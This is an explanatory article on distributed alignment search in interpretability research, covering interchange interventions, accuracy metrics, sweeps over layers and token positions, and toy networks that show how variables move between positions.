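# Locating high-level variables across token positions and layers with subspace search

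## What is being searched for, and where it could be

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network computes a particular quantity on the way to its output, and for finding the part of the network's internal state that carries it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

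A researcher using DAS starts with a guess about how the network solves a task, written as a small causal model with a few named variables. DAS then searches one of the network's activation vectors for a few directions that correspond to one of these variables. Overwriting the vector along those directions should change the output as the causal model predicts for a change in that variable. But a language model has many activation vectors, and the researcher has to pick one before the search can begin.

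### The grid of vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to each vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the result as a grid, with one vector for each token at each layer. If h(l, i) stands for the vector at layer l and token position i, the rule that fills in the grid is

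h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

The term m comes from a small feed-forward network that works on position i alone. The term a comes from attention and depends on the previous layer's vectors at position i and all earlier positions. The next-token prediction depends directly on only one cell of the grid, the top layer's vector at the last position.

The residual stream is a running sum at each token position, passed from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. Information moves between positions only through attention, so a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one.

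This wiring already limits where a piece of information can be and where changing a vector can affect the output. Since attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, a vector cannot depend on anything that comes after it in the text. In a multiple-choice prompt, for example, the vectors on the question's words cannot depend on the order of the options that follow. A change to a vector in the middle of the prompt can reach the output only if attention in some higher layer carries it to the last position, so changing a top-layer vector at any other position has no effect on the next token.

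A 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 1,280 candidate vectors, each with thousands of dimensions. A place where an experimenter intervenes is usually called a site, meaning one layer at one token position, or a stated set of such places.

### A causal model of a multiple-choice question

A high-level causal model has a few variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The network is also a causal model, a low-level one whose variables are its individual activations. The question is whether the high-level model accurately summarizes the network.

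One example is a task in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Each prompt gives the colour of an object and then asks for that colour, with four options to choose from. One prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour salmon meat is, and lists A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink. The correct next token is D. Everything needed to answer is in the prompt, so the task isolates the handling of the multiple-choice format from knowledge of the world.

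The causal model that Mueller and colleagues propose has two steps. It first uses the prompt to compute the correct option's position in the list, a number from 1 to 4 (not a token position). It then uses that number and the prompt to look up the letter at that position, which is the answer. The first step is a lookup table from prompts to numbers, so the model doesn't describe how the network matches "pink" in the statement with "pink" in the list. The hypothesis is that the network determines the position before retrieving the letter.

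A network could give the right answer every time without working like this. For example, it might go straight from the colour to the letter beside it and never represent the number 4. Its answers on ordinary prompts would be the same either way, so the test has to interfere with the computation.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses two prompts, a base input and a source input (called a counterfactual input in some papers). It runs the model on the base input while holding one part of the model at the value that part takes on the source input.

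We can work out the result in the causal model by hand. In this example, the base is the salmon prompt above, and the source is the same question with the options relabelled and reordered: E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white. The correct answer to the source is F, the third option in the list.

With no intervention, the causal model outputs D. Exchanging the position of the correct option replaces the base's 4 with a 3, so the causal model looks up the third letter in the base's own list and outputs C. Exchanging the answer letter copies the letter directly from the source, so the output is F, which is not among the base's options. One pair of prompts therefore gives a different output in each of the three cases.

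Other pairs tell less. Mueller and colleagues also use sources that change only the order of the options or only the letters.

| Options in the source | Correct answer to the source | Prediction if the position is exchanged | Prediction if the letter is exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | C | C |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L | D | L |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F | C | F |

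In the first row, the two variables predict the same output, so success there does not distinguish between them. In the second row, the position is 4 in both prompts, so exchanging it should change nothing, and an intervention with no effect would pass. Only the third row separates all the possibilities. The benchmark's main scores average over the three kinds of pair. For the position variable, an intervention that does nothing gets about a third of the pairs right, and so does one that makes the network repeat the source's answer. Scores on this variable therefore need to be compared with a baseline of about one third.

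The score itself is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For N pairs of base and source,

IIA = (number of pairs on which the network's output after the intervention equals the causal model's output after the corresponding intervention) / N

An IIA of 100% means that, on the tested pairs, changing the chosen part of the network has the same effect as changing the variable. Before scoring, Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the network gets either prompt wrong without any intervention. Their IIA therefore measures only how the network reaches correct answers and doesn't explain the network's mistakes.

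### Exchanging part of a vector

In the network, the simplest intervention is full-vector patching, which replaces the whole vector at a site with the vector from the source run. This often changes too much, because one vector can carry several variables at once. If a vector holds both the position of the correct option and the answer letter, patching moves both, and the result cannot match a causal model in which only one of them changed. At the last token position in the top layer, patching the whole vector makes the network give the source's answer whatever the base input was.

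So the experimenter wants to exchange part of the vector. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect that exchanging a subset of the coordinates (individual neurons) will work, because no coordinate axis has a special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

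Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network of two hidden units that computes whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the units are

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and the output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The network gets all four possible inputs right. Now let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, true). Exchanging the value of the first input should turn the answer from false to true. Copying h₁ over from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, and the answer stays false. It looks as if the network has no separate representation of its first input. But undo the 20-degree rotation, exchange the first of the rotated coordinates, and rotate forward again, and the sum comes to 1.88. The answer flips as it should. The variable was there all along, in a direction that lies between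 the two units.

DAS makes the same move in a space of any size. At the chosen site it replaces the base's vector as follows:

h ← h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

Here R is a matrix with k rows, each with as many entries as the activation vector. The rows are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Multiplying the difference h_source − h_base by R gives k numbers, which measure how far apart the two vectors are along each row's direction. Multiplying those numbers by Rᵀ gives a vector with the original dimension. Adding this to h_base produces a vector that matches the source along the k directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered vector. When k equals the dimension of the activation vector, RᵀR is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to full-vector patching.

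The two vectors can come from different token positions in the two prompts. Questions differ in length, and the correct option's place in the list varies, so Mueller and colleagues allow a site's token position to depend on the prompt. For example, the site can be the letter of the correct option. In the salmon pair, that is the token "D" in the base prompt and "F" in the source prompt, where it sits one line higher in the list.

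What remains is to find R, and DAS learns it from examples. R starts out as k random orthonormal directions. For each pair of prompts, the network runs on the base with the exchange in place, and the causal model supplies the label, which for the salmon pair is C when the variable is the position of the correct option. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label:

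loss(R) = average over pairs of −log p(label | base, with the exchange defined by R)

Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, while a suitable parameterisation keeps R's rows orthonormal. The network's weights and the causal model stay frozen, so training only searches for directions through which the existing network already responds in the predicted way.

The researcher chooses k. For the colour question, Mueller and colleagues set k to 16 for the position of the correct option and to half the residual stream's dimension for the answer letter, reasoning that token embeddings occupy a higher-dimensional space. They train on about 300 examples, a small set compared with those for their other tasks. Boundless DAS, a later variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the directions.

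### The site has to come from somewhere

The training objective is defined on a vector h but does not determine which layer and token position h should come from. Gradient descent can rotate the k directions freely within the space of h, but it cannot move them to another layer or token. Training therefore returns the best subspace at the chosen site, even if that site encodes the variable poorly.

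Earlier work matched variables with groups of neurons by trying candidate groups one after another. With DAS, Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of enumerating neuron groups within a representation. On a small network that compares two pairs of objects, the best IIA from brute-force search was 0.60, against as much as 1.00 for DAS. The researcher still had to choose the representation. The 2023 paper lists the target set of neurons, together with the sizes of the subspaces, among the "discrete hyperparameters".

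In principle, DAS could take all the token positions at once, joined into one long vector, and learn by gradient descent which of them matter. Geiger and colleagues considered this for BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional vectors, but found the rotation matrix too large. The full matrix has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, for one token, and would have more than 900 million for 40 tokens together. The researchers instead looked at only the classification token, whose vector BERT uses to make its final prediction.

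They still had to pick a layer, and the choice made a large difference. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the causal model had two variables, one for whether a negation is present and one for whether the word that differs between the sentences entails its counterpart. With 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works, but the gap between layers is much too wide for that to explain. A low score is evidence against the variable only at the site tested. A researcher who had tried only layer 7 would have concluded that the causal model described the network poorly, even though there was a nearly perfect match two layers up.

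Later experiments have also depended on a supplied site. In *HyperDAS* (2025), Sun, Huang and colleagues criticise DAS for presupposing a brute-force search over possible locations, and they present a system that chooses token positions automatically. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues either searched over layers and a list of plausible tokens or used locations that earlier studies had found. For the colour question, Mueller and colleagues picked two token positions by hand, the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option, and tried both at every layer. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax, is more exhaustive and trains DAS at every position of the test sentences and every layer of the models.

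## Sweeping a grid of layers and positions

When nobody knows in advance which site carries a variable, the simplest approach is to try many and compare them. A grid sweep trains and scores a separate subspace at every chosen combination of layer and token position. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a variable in the causal model and generate labelled pairs of base and source inputs. Set some pairs aside for scoring.
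2. List the sites, by choosing a set of layers and a set of token positions and taking every combination of the two.
3. Train a subspace with DAS at each site. If time allows, repeat from other random starting points (seeds).
4. Score each trained subspace on the pairs set aside, usually by IIA.
5. Draw a heat map with token positions along one axis and layers along the other, and colour each cell by its score.

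The runs share only the network and the data. Two neighbouring cells can both score well with quite different directions, so a band of high scores across several layers doesn't mean that the variable stays in one fixed subspace. Testing that would require applying the directions trained at one layer to another layer.

### Pairs, layers, seeds and subspace size

The choice of input pairs can change the map completely, as Mueller and colleagues found with two-digit addition. Their causal model includes a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, exchanging the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. In one set of pairs, the source always had the opposite carry from the base and differed in nothing else that mattered. The resulting map for Llama-3.1 8B seemed to show the carry at the last token in the middle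 layers. But in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so a subspace holding the tens digit would have scored just as well. When the researchers drew the sources at random, which breaks this link, the high scores disappeared. They concluded that the first map probably showed where the tens digit was.

A sweep often samples only some layers, so the choice of layers matters. In another of their tasks, Mueller and colleagues looked for the country of a city named in the prompt. DAS reached high IIA at the last token in layers 18 and 19 of Gemma-2 2B. A sweep of every fifth layer, starting from 0, would have skipped both.

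When the best score is at the edge of the sampled range, the search may have missed a better site. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit problems at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, both just after the preceding column and just before the column that needs the carry. For both versions of the model tested, the best site was at layer 7, just before the target column. Since 7 was the lowest layer sampled, a better site could be in an earlier layer or between layers 7 and 15. On 64 held-out pairs, the two chosen interventions produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) and eight pairs (12.5%). This is good evidence that those two subspaces don't represent the carry, but the search was too coarse to rule out that it is represented elsewhere in the model.

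Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution with some seeds, so researchers often train several times at a site and keep the best run. This favours lucky runs, which biases the score upward. The four-digit study avoided this bias in its final score by choosing among three seeds on 256 tuning pairs before evaluating on the held-out pairs.

The subspace dimension k affects the whole map. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country of a city, without changing others, such as its language. The paper compared feature sets ranging from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger sets generally changed both the target attribute and the other attributes more often. If the input pairs only test whether the output changes, a larger k will therefore tend to give more cells of the map high scores. Pairs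 where the output should stay the same help counteract this.

One can also sweep the subspace size k together with the layer, as Geiger and colleagues did in their BERT experiment, or learn it separately for each cell with Boundless DAS. In successful runs on the language model Alpaca, each variable occupied 5–10% of the dimensions. Where training did not produce a useful subspace, k shrank to zero, so nothing was exchanged.

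### Naming positions

Each column of the heat map combines results from hundreds of prompts, so it has to refer to the same part of the text in all of them. With a fixed template, the token index can be enough. If every price in a prompt has one digit before the decimal point and two after it, token 75 always falls on the same part of the text. But if one prompt contains a two-token name and the next a three-token name, everything after the name shifts by one, and a column labelled by index mixes different parts of the sentence. A variable reliably located at the verb would then be split across two columns, with mediocre scores in both.

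The alternative is to name positions by role. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, uses sentences built from templates with regions such as subject, preposition and verb. The base and source sentences can split into different numbers of tokens, so the researchers matched them at the last token of each region. This is sensible because no earlier token in the region can reflect all of it, but it leaves those earlier tokens untested, and the network may have used one of them.

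Roles get harder to match when the sentences differ more. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. When a region had several tokens, they intervened on a pooled representation of the whole span, so the results don't show which token in the span mattered. In French, "que" and "il" merge into "qu'il", so when two template positions fell on a single token, they evaluated both interventions there. In one construction, German and Dutch put the verb at the end of the clause, where it doesn't line up with the verb in the other languages, so they dropped the verb position for those two languages and compared only the remaining five positions.

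A role can also depend on the content of the prompt, like the letter of the correct option in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. They call a vector chosen this way "dynamically selected". The site then follows the correct option's letter when the options change order. But the experimenter needs the right answer to find the site, so the choice of location already contains information about the variable. Such a role is useful for testing a specific hypothesis about where the network stores the answer, but less useful for someone who doesn't have one yet.

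The rules also allow any token, but the benchmark's own DAS experiments test only a few, chosen by hand. For addition they use the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, and for facts about cities they use the last token of the prompt and the last token of the city's name. The multiple-choice experiments test only two positions, so they can't show whether the variable is also on other tokens, such as the colour word next to the correct letter. A low score on the carry variable could mean that the network represents it at an untested token. The researchers suggest two other explanations, that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures.

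In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues tested a single position, the last token of the entity's name, at all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. If the tokeniser splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", they would test only "is". They chose this position because earlier studies suggested that a model gathers information about an entity there, and they described the restriction as a simplification for establishing baselines. They also warned that an attribute could be distributed over several tokens or layers. This search can't detect an attribute held mainly on the first part of the name, or one that has already moved to the end of the prompt. It would therefore miss the high scores that Mueller and colleagues found for the country at the prompt's last token, in layers 18 and 19.

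Huang and colleagues tested only one token position, but their results varied clearly by layer. Using a version of DAS that is also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, they could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8 on. The share of cases in which the other attributes stayed the same rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score was highest. A map that showed only successful changes would have suggested an earlier layer than one that also counted side effects.

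### Cells whose scores say little about the hypothesis

The transformer's architecture determines some cells of a heat map, whatever the network is doing. If the base and source are identical up to a certain word, exchanging the vectors before that word has no effect. Exchanging top-layer vectors also has no effect, except at the last position.

Other cells score high for uninteresting reasons. In the lowest layers, the vector at a word's position encodes little more than the word itself, so exchanging it is close to editing the prompt. In Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, DAS could exchange the answer letter at practically every layer. High scores in the lowest layers are expected there, because one of the two positions tried was the letter of the correct option. In the top layers, the vector at the last position holds the network's answer. If the causal model predicts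 the source's answer for every pair, exchanging that vector will succeed even if the hypothesis about the intermediate steps is wrong.

The cells in between are more informative. Arora and colleagues argue that information from the input can affect the output only if it is present at some token in every layer's residual stream. So if a feature of the input influences the answer, a complete sweep should find at least one hot cell in every layer. A layer with no hot cells suggests that the search missed something, perhaps because it left out a position, k was too small, or the information was split between several positions. This argument applies only to features already present in the input. If the network computes an intermediate variable, such as the position of the correct option, in a middle layer, the cells below that layer should be cold for that variable.

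### The Alpaca sweep

*Interpretability at Scale* applied this kind of sweep in 2023 to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, for example 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

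The researchers compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly but use different intermediate variables. The first checks whether the price is above the lower bound and leaves the rest to the output step. The second checks the price against each bound separately. The third computes the midpoint between the bounds and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the interval. The fourth stores the two bounds as one interval and passes it to the output step.

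The researchers trained Boundless DAS at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The positions ran from the first digit of the price to the last token of the prompt, including line breaks and other tokens from Alpaca's standard template. The token just before the price served as a control. Each run used 20,000 pairs for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. For each combination of layer and position, they ran three seeds and reported the one with the highest IIA.

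| Hypothesis | Variable exchanged | Highest IIA on the map | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.40 |
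| Bracket identity | The interval between the bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.48 |

The last column explains how the published map was coloured. With only two possible answers, an intervention can be right about half the time without touching the variable, while Alpaca's own errors limit how high IIA can usually go. The researchers therefore rescaled each score:

colour = (IIA − floor) / (task accuracy − floor)

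The paper describes the floor either as the IIA from a random rotation or as the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer. The table uses the random rotation for the floor and a task accuracy of 0.85. A raw IIA of 0.72 looks fairly close to 0.86, but after rescaling, the first covers about half of the available range and the second covers all of it. Rescaled values can exceed 1 because an exchange sometimes corrects a prompt that Alpaca would otherwise get wrong.

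Rescaling also changes how low-scoring cells look. A cell coloured as zero on the left-boundary map can have a raw IIA of 0.50. To compare colours between two maps, the reader needs to know the floor for each, and here the floors differ by 0.10. The direction of the layer axis is also worth checking, because an earlier version of this figure had the layers upside down, according to a correction to the paper.

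For the two boundary hypotheses, the high scores run from the early positions in low layers to the last position in high layers. Scores improve once the model has processed one or two tokens beyond the price, and position 75 scores higher than every position before it. IIA for the two-boundary hypothesis reaches 0.83 at position 75 and layer 10, close to the map's maximum. Scores drop suddenly at positions 76 to 79 and rise again at the last token. The researchers read this as the model completing the boundary checks around position 75 and layer 10, then copying the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. The sweep skipped layers 6 to 9, so the checks could be complete a few layers before layer 10.

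For the other two hypotheses, scores are spread over all positions, with some emphasis on the last token. The researchers conclude that these hypotheses are inaccurate, but the evidence is weaker than for the boundary checks because the sweep began at the first digit of the price. That starting point is reasonable for the boundary checks, since whether the price is above the lower bound can't be known before the price appears. But the mid-point and the interval depend only on the bounds, which appear earlier, in the instruction. Alpaca could compute either one there and retrieve it at later tokens through attention, in which case the sweep would not have covered the site where it was stored. For the same reason, the token before the price is a proper control for the boundary checks but not for these two variables.

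The researchers next tested whether the map would stay similar when the prompts changed. They computed the Pearson correlation between IIA values in the original map and those in a new one, treating each cell as a data point.

| Change to the prompts | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
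| Only prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Different price bounds from those in training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| An irrelevant sentence placed before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The test with new price bounds uses the left-boundary map, and the other comparisons use the two-boundary map. In the test with new bounds, the researchers trained the subspaces on prompts asking about prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used them on prompts asking about 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The highest IIA didn't fall, which is good evidence that the subspaces hold the result of a comparison and aren't tied to particular prices.

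The irrelevant sentences, such as one about koalas taking naps, push every later token to a higher index, so cells can be compared only by their place in the query. The correlation of 0.99 suggests that the pattern depends on that place rather than on distance from the start of the prompt.

Changing the answer words mainly affected results near the output. The correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.92 when the researchers left out the top three layers at the last position, which fits the expectation that those cells partly reflect the word the model is about to produce. In lower layers, subspaces trained with "yes" and "no" still worked with "True" and "False".

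A high correlation between maps doesn't mean their scores are similar, though, because Pearson correlation ignores the overall level. If every score on a map fell halfway towards the floor, the correlation with the original would still be 1.00. For the prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, the correlation is 0.84 even though the highest IIA falls from 0.86 to 0.71. The paper reports both figures. The correlation shows that the hot cells are mostly in the same places, while the highest IIA measures how well the best of them works. The project page, *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), adds that the method can rank proposed alignments by IIA but can't determine why one failed.

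### English filler-gap sentences

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) used a denser grid and a much smaller subspace to study sentences such as "I know who the man liked." Here "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes at the start of the clause. Linguists call the moved word a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Replacing "who" with "that" changes only one word, but the sentence then needs an object after the verb. A model that has processed both versions correctly should predict a full stop after "liked" in the first and an object such as "him" in the second.

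The researchers tested whether language models handle different constructions of this kind with the same internal mechanism, using seven constructions that included questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). They ran their main experiments on a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia series and repeated them on models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained DAS with k = 1, a single direction, at every layer and every position from the filler onward. In most pairs, the two sentences are identical before the filler, so there would have been nothing to exchange at an earlier position.

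They named the positions by role: filler, article, noun, verb. This is risky when two words in a sentence share a role. "I know who the nurse said that the man liked" has two verbs, but only "liked" is followed by the gap. The researchers tested directions trained on one-clause sentences at both verbs. The directions worked from the filler to the first noun, where the longer sentence still looks like a short one. They stopped working well at "said", then gradually recovered, with a clear effect at "liked". Someone who matched the first verb of each sentence could have concluded that the mechanism doesn't transfer to longer sentences at all.

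The study doesn't use IIA. Its score, ODDS, comes from Arora and colleagues and measures how far an intervention shifts the balance between two possible next tokens. If y_b is the token that fits the base and y_s the token that fits the source, then

ODDS = log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_s)) × (p*(y_s) / p*(y_b)) ]

Here p is the model's probability for the token on the base input without intervention, and p* is its probability after the exchange. A score of zero means the exchange had no effect. If the model first favours "him" over the full stop by 9 to 1, and after the exchange favours the full stop by 4 to 1, the score is log(9 × 4), or about 3.6.

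ODDS measures partial effects that IIA misses, but it doesn't measure how often the answer changes. An intervention that shifts the odds from 99:1 to 1:1 scores 4.6 without making the new token more likely than the old one. An intervention that shifts them from 2:1 to 1:2 changes the preferred token but scores only 1.4. The highest-scoring cells can therefore differ between ODDS and IIA maps of the same network.

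To compare constructions, Boguraev and colleagues reduced each column of the map to one number. They averaged ODDS over the test sentences in each cell, then took the highest value over all layers, which they call MAX ODDS. They used the maximum because they wanted to locate a feature, and the highest score marks the place where intervening on it has the most effect. By this measure, directions trained on some filler-gap constructions transferred to others significantly better than to two control tasks, subject-verb agreement and predicting what follows transitive and intransitive verbs. This was true at every position in the one-clause sentences. The result supports the claim that the constructions share a mechanism, but MAX ODDS leaves out much about where that mechanism is.

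The layer is the first thing to go. Two invented maps show the problem:

| Layer | Map A: filler | Map A: noun | Map A: verb | Map B: filler | Map B: noun | Map B: verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Low | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest over layers | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

In map A, the best position changes from one layer to the next. In map B, the middle layer has the information at all three positions. The maps describe different computations but have the same bottom row. The summary also treats a position that works at one layer the same as one that works at twenty layers.

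Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also plot the scores layer by layer in their multilingual study, and the pattern looks more like map A. Early positions have their effect in early layers, middle positions in middle layers, and the final position in later layers. The highest score for each position alone would show that all the positions matter at some layer, but not that they matter in sequence.

The English study's main chart also divides each MAX ODDS by the value for the constructions used in training. This makes transfer easier to compare but removes the differences between positions, which readers can recover from the study's regression coefficients. For training constructions with the same kind of filler ("who" for people, "what" for things), the fitted values in the 1.4-billion-parameter model are about 4.0 at the filler, 4.0 at the article, 3.0 at the noun and 11.6 at the verb. The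 chart shows all four as 1.00. The direction at the verb has by far the largest effect on the next token, as expected, since the verb is the last word before the prediction.

Dividing one maximum by another can also mislead because the two may come from different layers. Suppose a direction trained at layer 15 scores 8 on its own construction and 1 on another, while a direction trained at layer 3 scores 3 on both. Dividing the highest score on the other construction (3) by the highest score on the training construction (8) gives a reported transfer of about 38%, but the transfer is 13% at layer 15 and 100% at layer 3.

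Other summaries lose different information. Arora and colleagues take the highest score over positions at each layer and then average over layers. This suits their argument that every layer should have a high-scoring cell, but it doesn't show which position scored highest. Mueller and colleagues also take the best position at each layer, but they report both the best layer and the average over layers. For the position of the correct option in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, learning a subspace seems to make almost no difference if only the best layer is reported, since DAS reaches an IIA of 100% and exchanging the whole vector reaches 99%. Averaged over layers, the figures are 78% and 49%.

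Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald also print their full maps, so readers can check the layers, but their significance tests and regressions use only the maxima.

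## Variables that move between positions as layers go by

On the Alpaca map, the highest scores for the boundary checks run diagonally, from tokens near the price in lower layers to the last token in higher ones. Many heat maps have this shape, because whatever a transformer needs for its answer must reach the last position by the top layer. The diagonal doesn't show whether the last token receives the same variable or a different one computed from it, or whether the earlier token keeps its own copy. A network small enough to work through by hand helps separate these cases.

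### A network that copies one bit

The toy network has four tokens and eight layers. Token 2 is either "on" or "off", and the task is to repeat it after token 4. Let b be +1 for "on" and −1 for "off". The embedding of token 2 contains b times a direction u. In layer 3, an attention head at token 4 reads the amount of u at token 2 and adds that amount to token 4's vector along a different direction, v:

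h(3, 4) = h(2, 4) + [u · h(2, 2)] v

No other part of the network reads or changes u or v. At the end, the network outputs "on" if the amount of v at token 4 is above zero, and "off" otherwise.

Now take two prompts that differ only in token 2 and exchange the vector at one site. Layer 0 is the embedding.

| Exchange after layer | At token 2 | At token 4 | Bit present at token 2? | Bit present at token 4? |
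|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Output changes | No effect | Yes | No |
| 3 to 8 | No effect | Output changes | Yes | Yes |

Exchanges at tokens 1 and 3 never have an effect. An exchange at token 2 after layer 3 has no effect either, because the head in layer 3 has already used the vectors that come out of layer 2. The bit is still at token 2, however, because no layer has removed it from the residual stream. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a vector, would find the bit there in every layer with perfect accuracy. Probes measure what information a vector contains, while interchange interventions measure what the rest of the network still uses from it. A heat map of probe scores and a heat map of IIA can therefore disagree completely about token 2 even though both are correct.

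"No longer read" applies only to this prompt and this output. If the text continued with another question about token 2, the model could still retrieve the bit from there at a later token.

### Readers at two depths

In a real network, several heads may use the same variable, and they don't all act in the same layer. Suppose the toy network has two heads that copy the bit to token 4, one in layer 3 with weight w and one in layer 6 with weight 1 − w. The final amount of v at token 4 is

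s = w × (bit at token 2 after layer 2) + (1 − w) × (bit at token 2 after layer 5)

Without an intervention, both terms contain the same bit and s equals b, as before. If we exchange token 2 after layer 3, 4 or 5, the earlier head has already copied the base's bit, and only the later head copies the source's. If we instead exchange token 4 after one of those layers, we bring in what the earlier head copied in the source run, and the later head then adds the base's bit.

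With w = ½, both exchanges give s = 0, halfway between the two answers. The table is for the case where half the pairs have "on" as the base and half have "off".

| Exchange after layer | Share of the full change in s, token 2 | Share of the full change in s, token 4 | IIA, token 2 | IIA, token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

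The 50% IIA in the middle row depends on how the network breaks ties. Since s = 0 counts as "off", the exchange succeeds when the source is "off" and fails when it is "on".

The dip appears because the variable is at both positions during these three layers, so exchanging either one replaces only half of what the output depends on. Training a better subspace at either site wouldn't help, since the other half isn't in that vector. Exchanging both tokens together restores the full effect. Someone who saw only the heat map might conclude that the variable disappears for three layers or passes through a token outside the sweep.

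IIA can also miss a split between readers. With w = 0.7, exchanging token 4 after layer 3 moves s 70% of the way and always changes the answer, while exchanging token 2 moves it 30% of the way and never does. The IIA map would be the same as for a network with a single reader in layer 3. A graded score such as ODDS would show that some of the influence still arrives in layer 6.

### Copied, changed or left behind

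So far, token 4 has received the bit itself, but a transformed bit could produce the same heat map. Suppose token 3 is either "same" or "opposite", and the task is to repeat the bit after "same" and flip it after "opposite". In one version of the network, token 4 copies the bit in layer 3 and reads token 3 only in layer 7. In another, token 4 reads both tokens in layer 3 and keeps only the answer. If the base and source always have the same word at token 3, the two versions produce identical heat maps.

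Pairs that differ at token 3 can separate them. The table shows the output after swapping token 4's vector in layers 3 to 6.

| Base | Source | If the exchange does nothing | If token 4 holds the bit | If token 4 holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, same | on, opposite | off | on | off |
| off, same | off, opposite | off | off | on |

Together, the two pairs give a different pattern for each possibility, but neither pair is enough alone. The researcher doesn't need to know which heads moved the information to use this test, but must have thought of the alternative variable beforehand.

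Another test is to take the directions DAS learned at the old position and exchange the same directions at the new one. If this works, the same variable is probably at both places in the same form. If it fails, the result is hard to interpret, because each attention head has its own matrices for reading and writing, and a copy can easily end up in different directions. In the toy network, the test fails even when the bit arrives unchanged, because the head reads it along u and writes it along v. If the researcher knows which head copied the variable, multiplying u by that head's value and output matrices gives the direction to try at the new position. This is much less exact when there are many heads and feed-forward layers in between.

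Blocking the attention route tests whether information passes from one position to the other. The researcher sets the attention from token 4 to token 2 to zero in certain layers and runs the network as usual. In the network with one reader, blocking layer 3 removes the bit from the answer, while blocking layers 4 to 8 changes nothing, so the copy left at token 2 has no influence on token 4 after layer 3. In the network with two readers, blocking only layer 6 would remove half of s. But a head may carry several variables, so blocking it can damage the output by removing variables other than the one under study.

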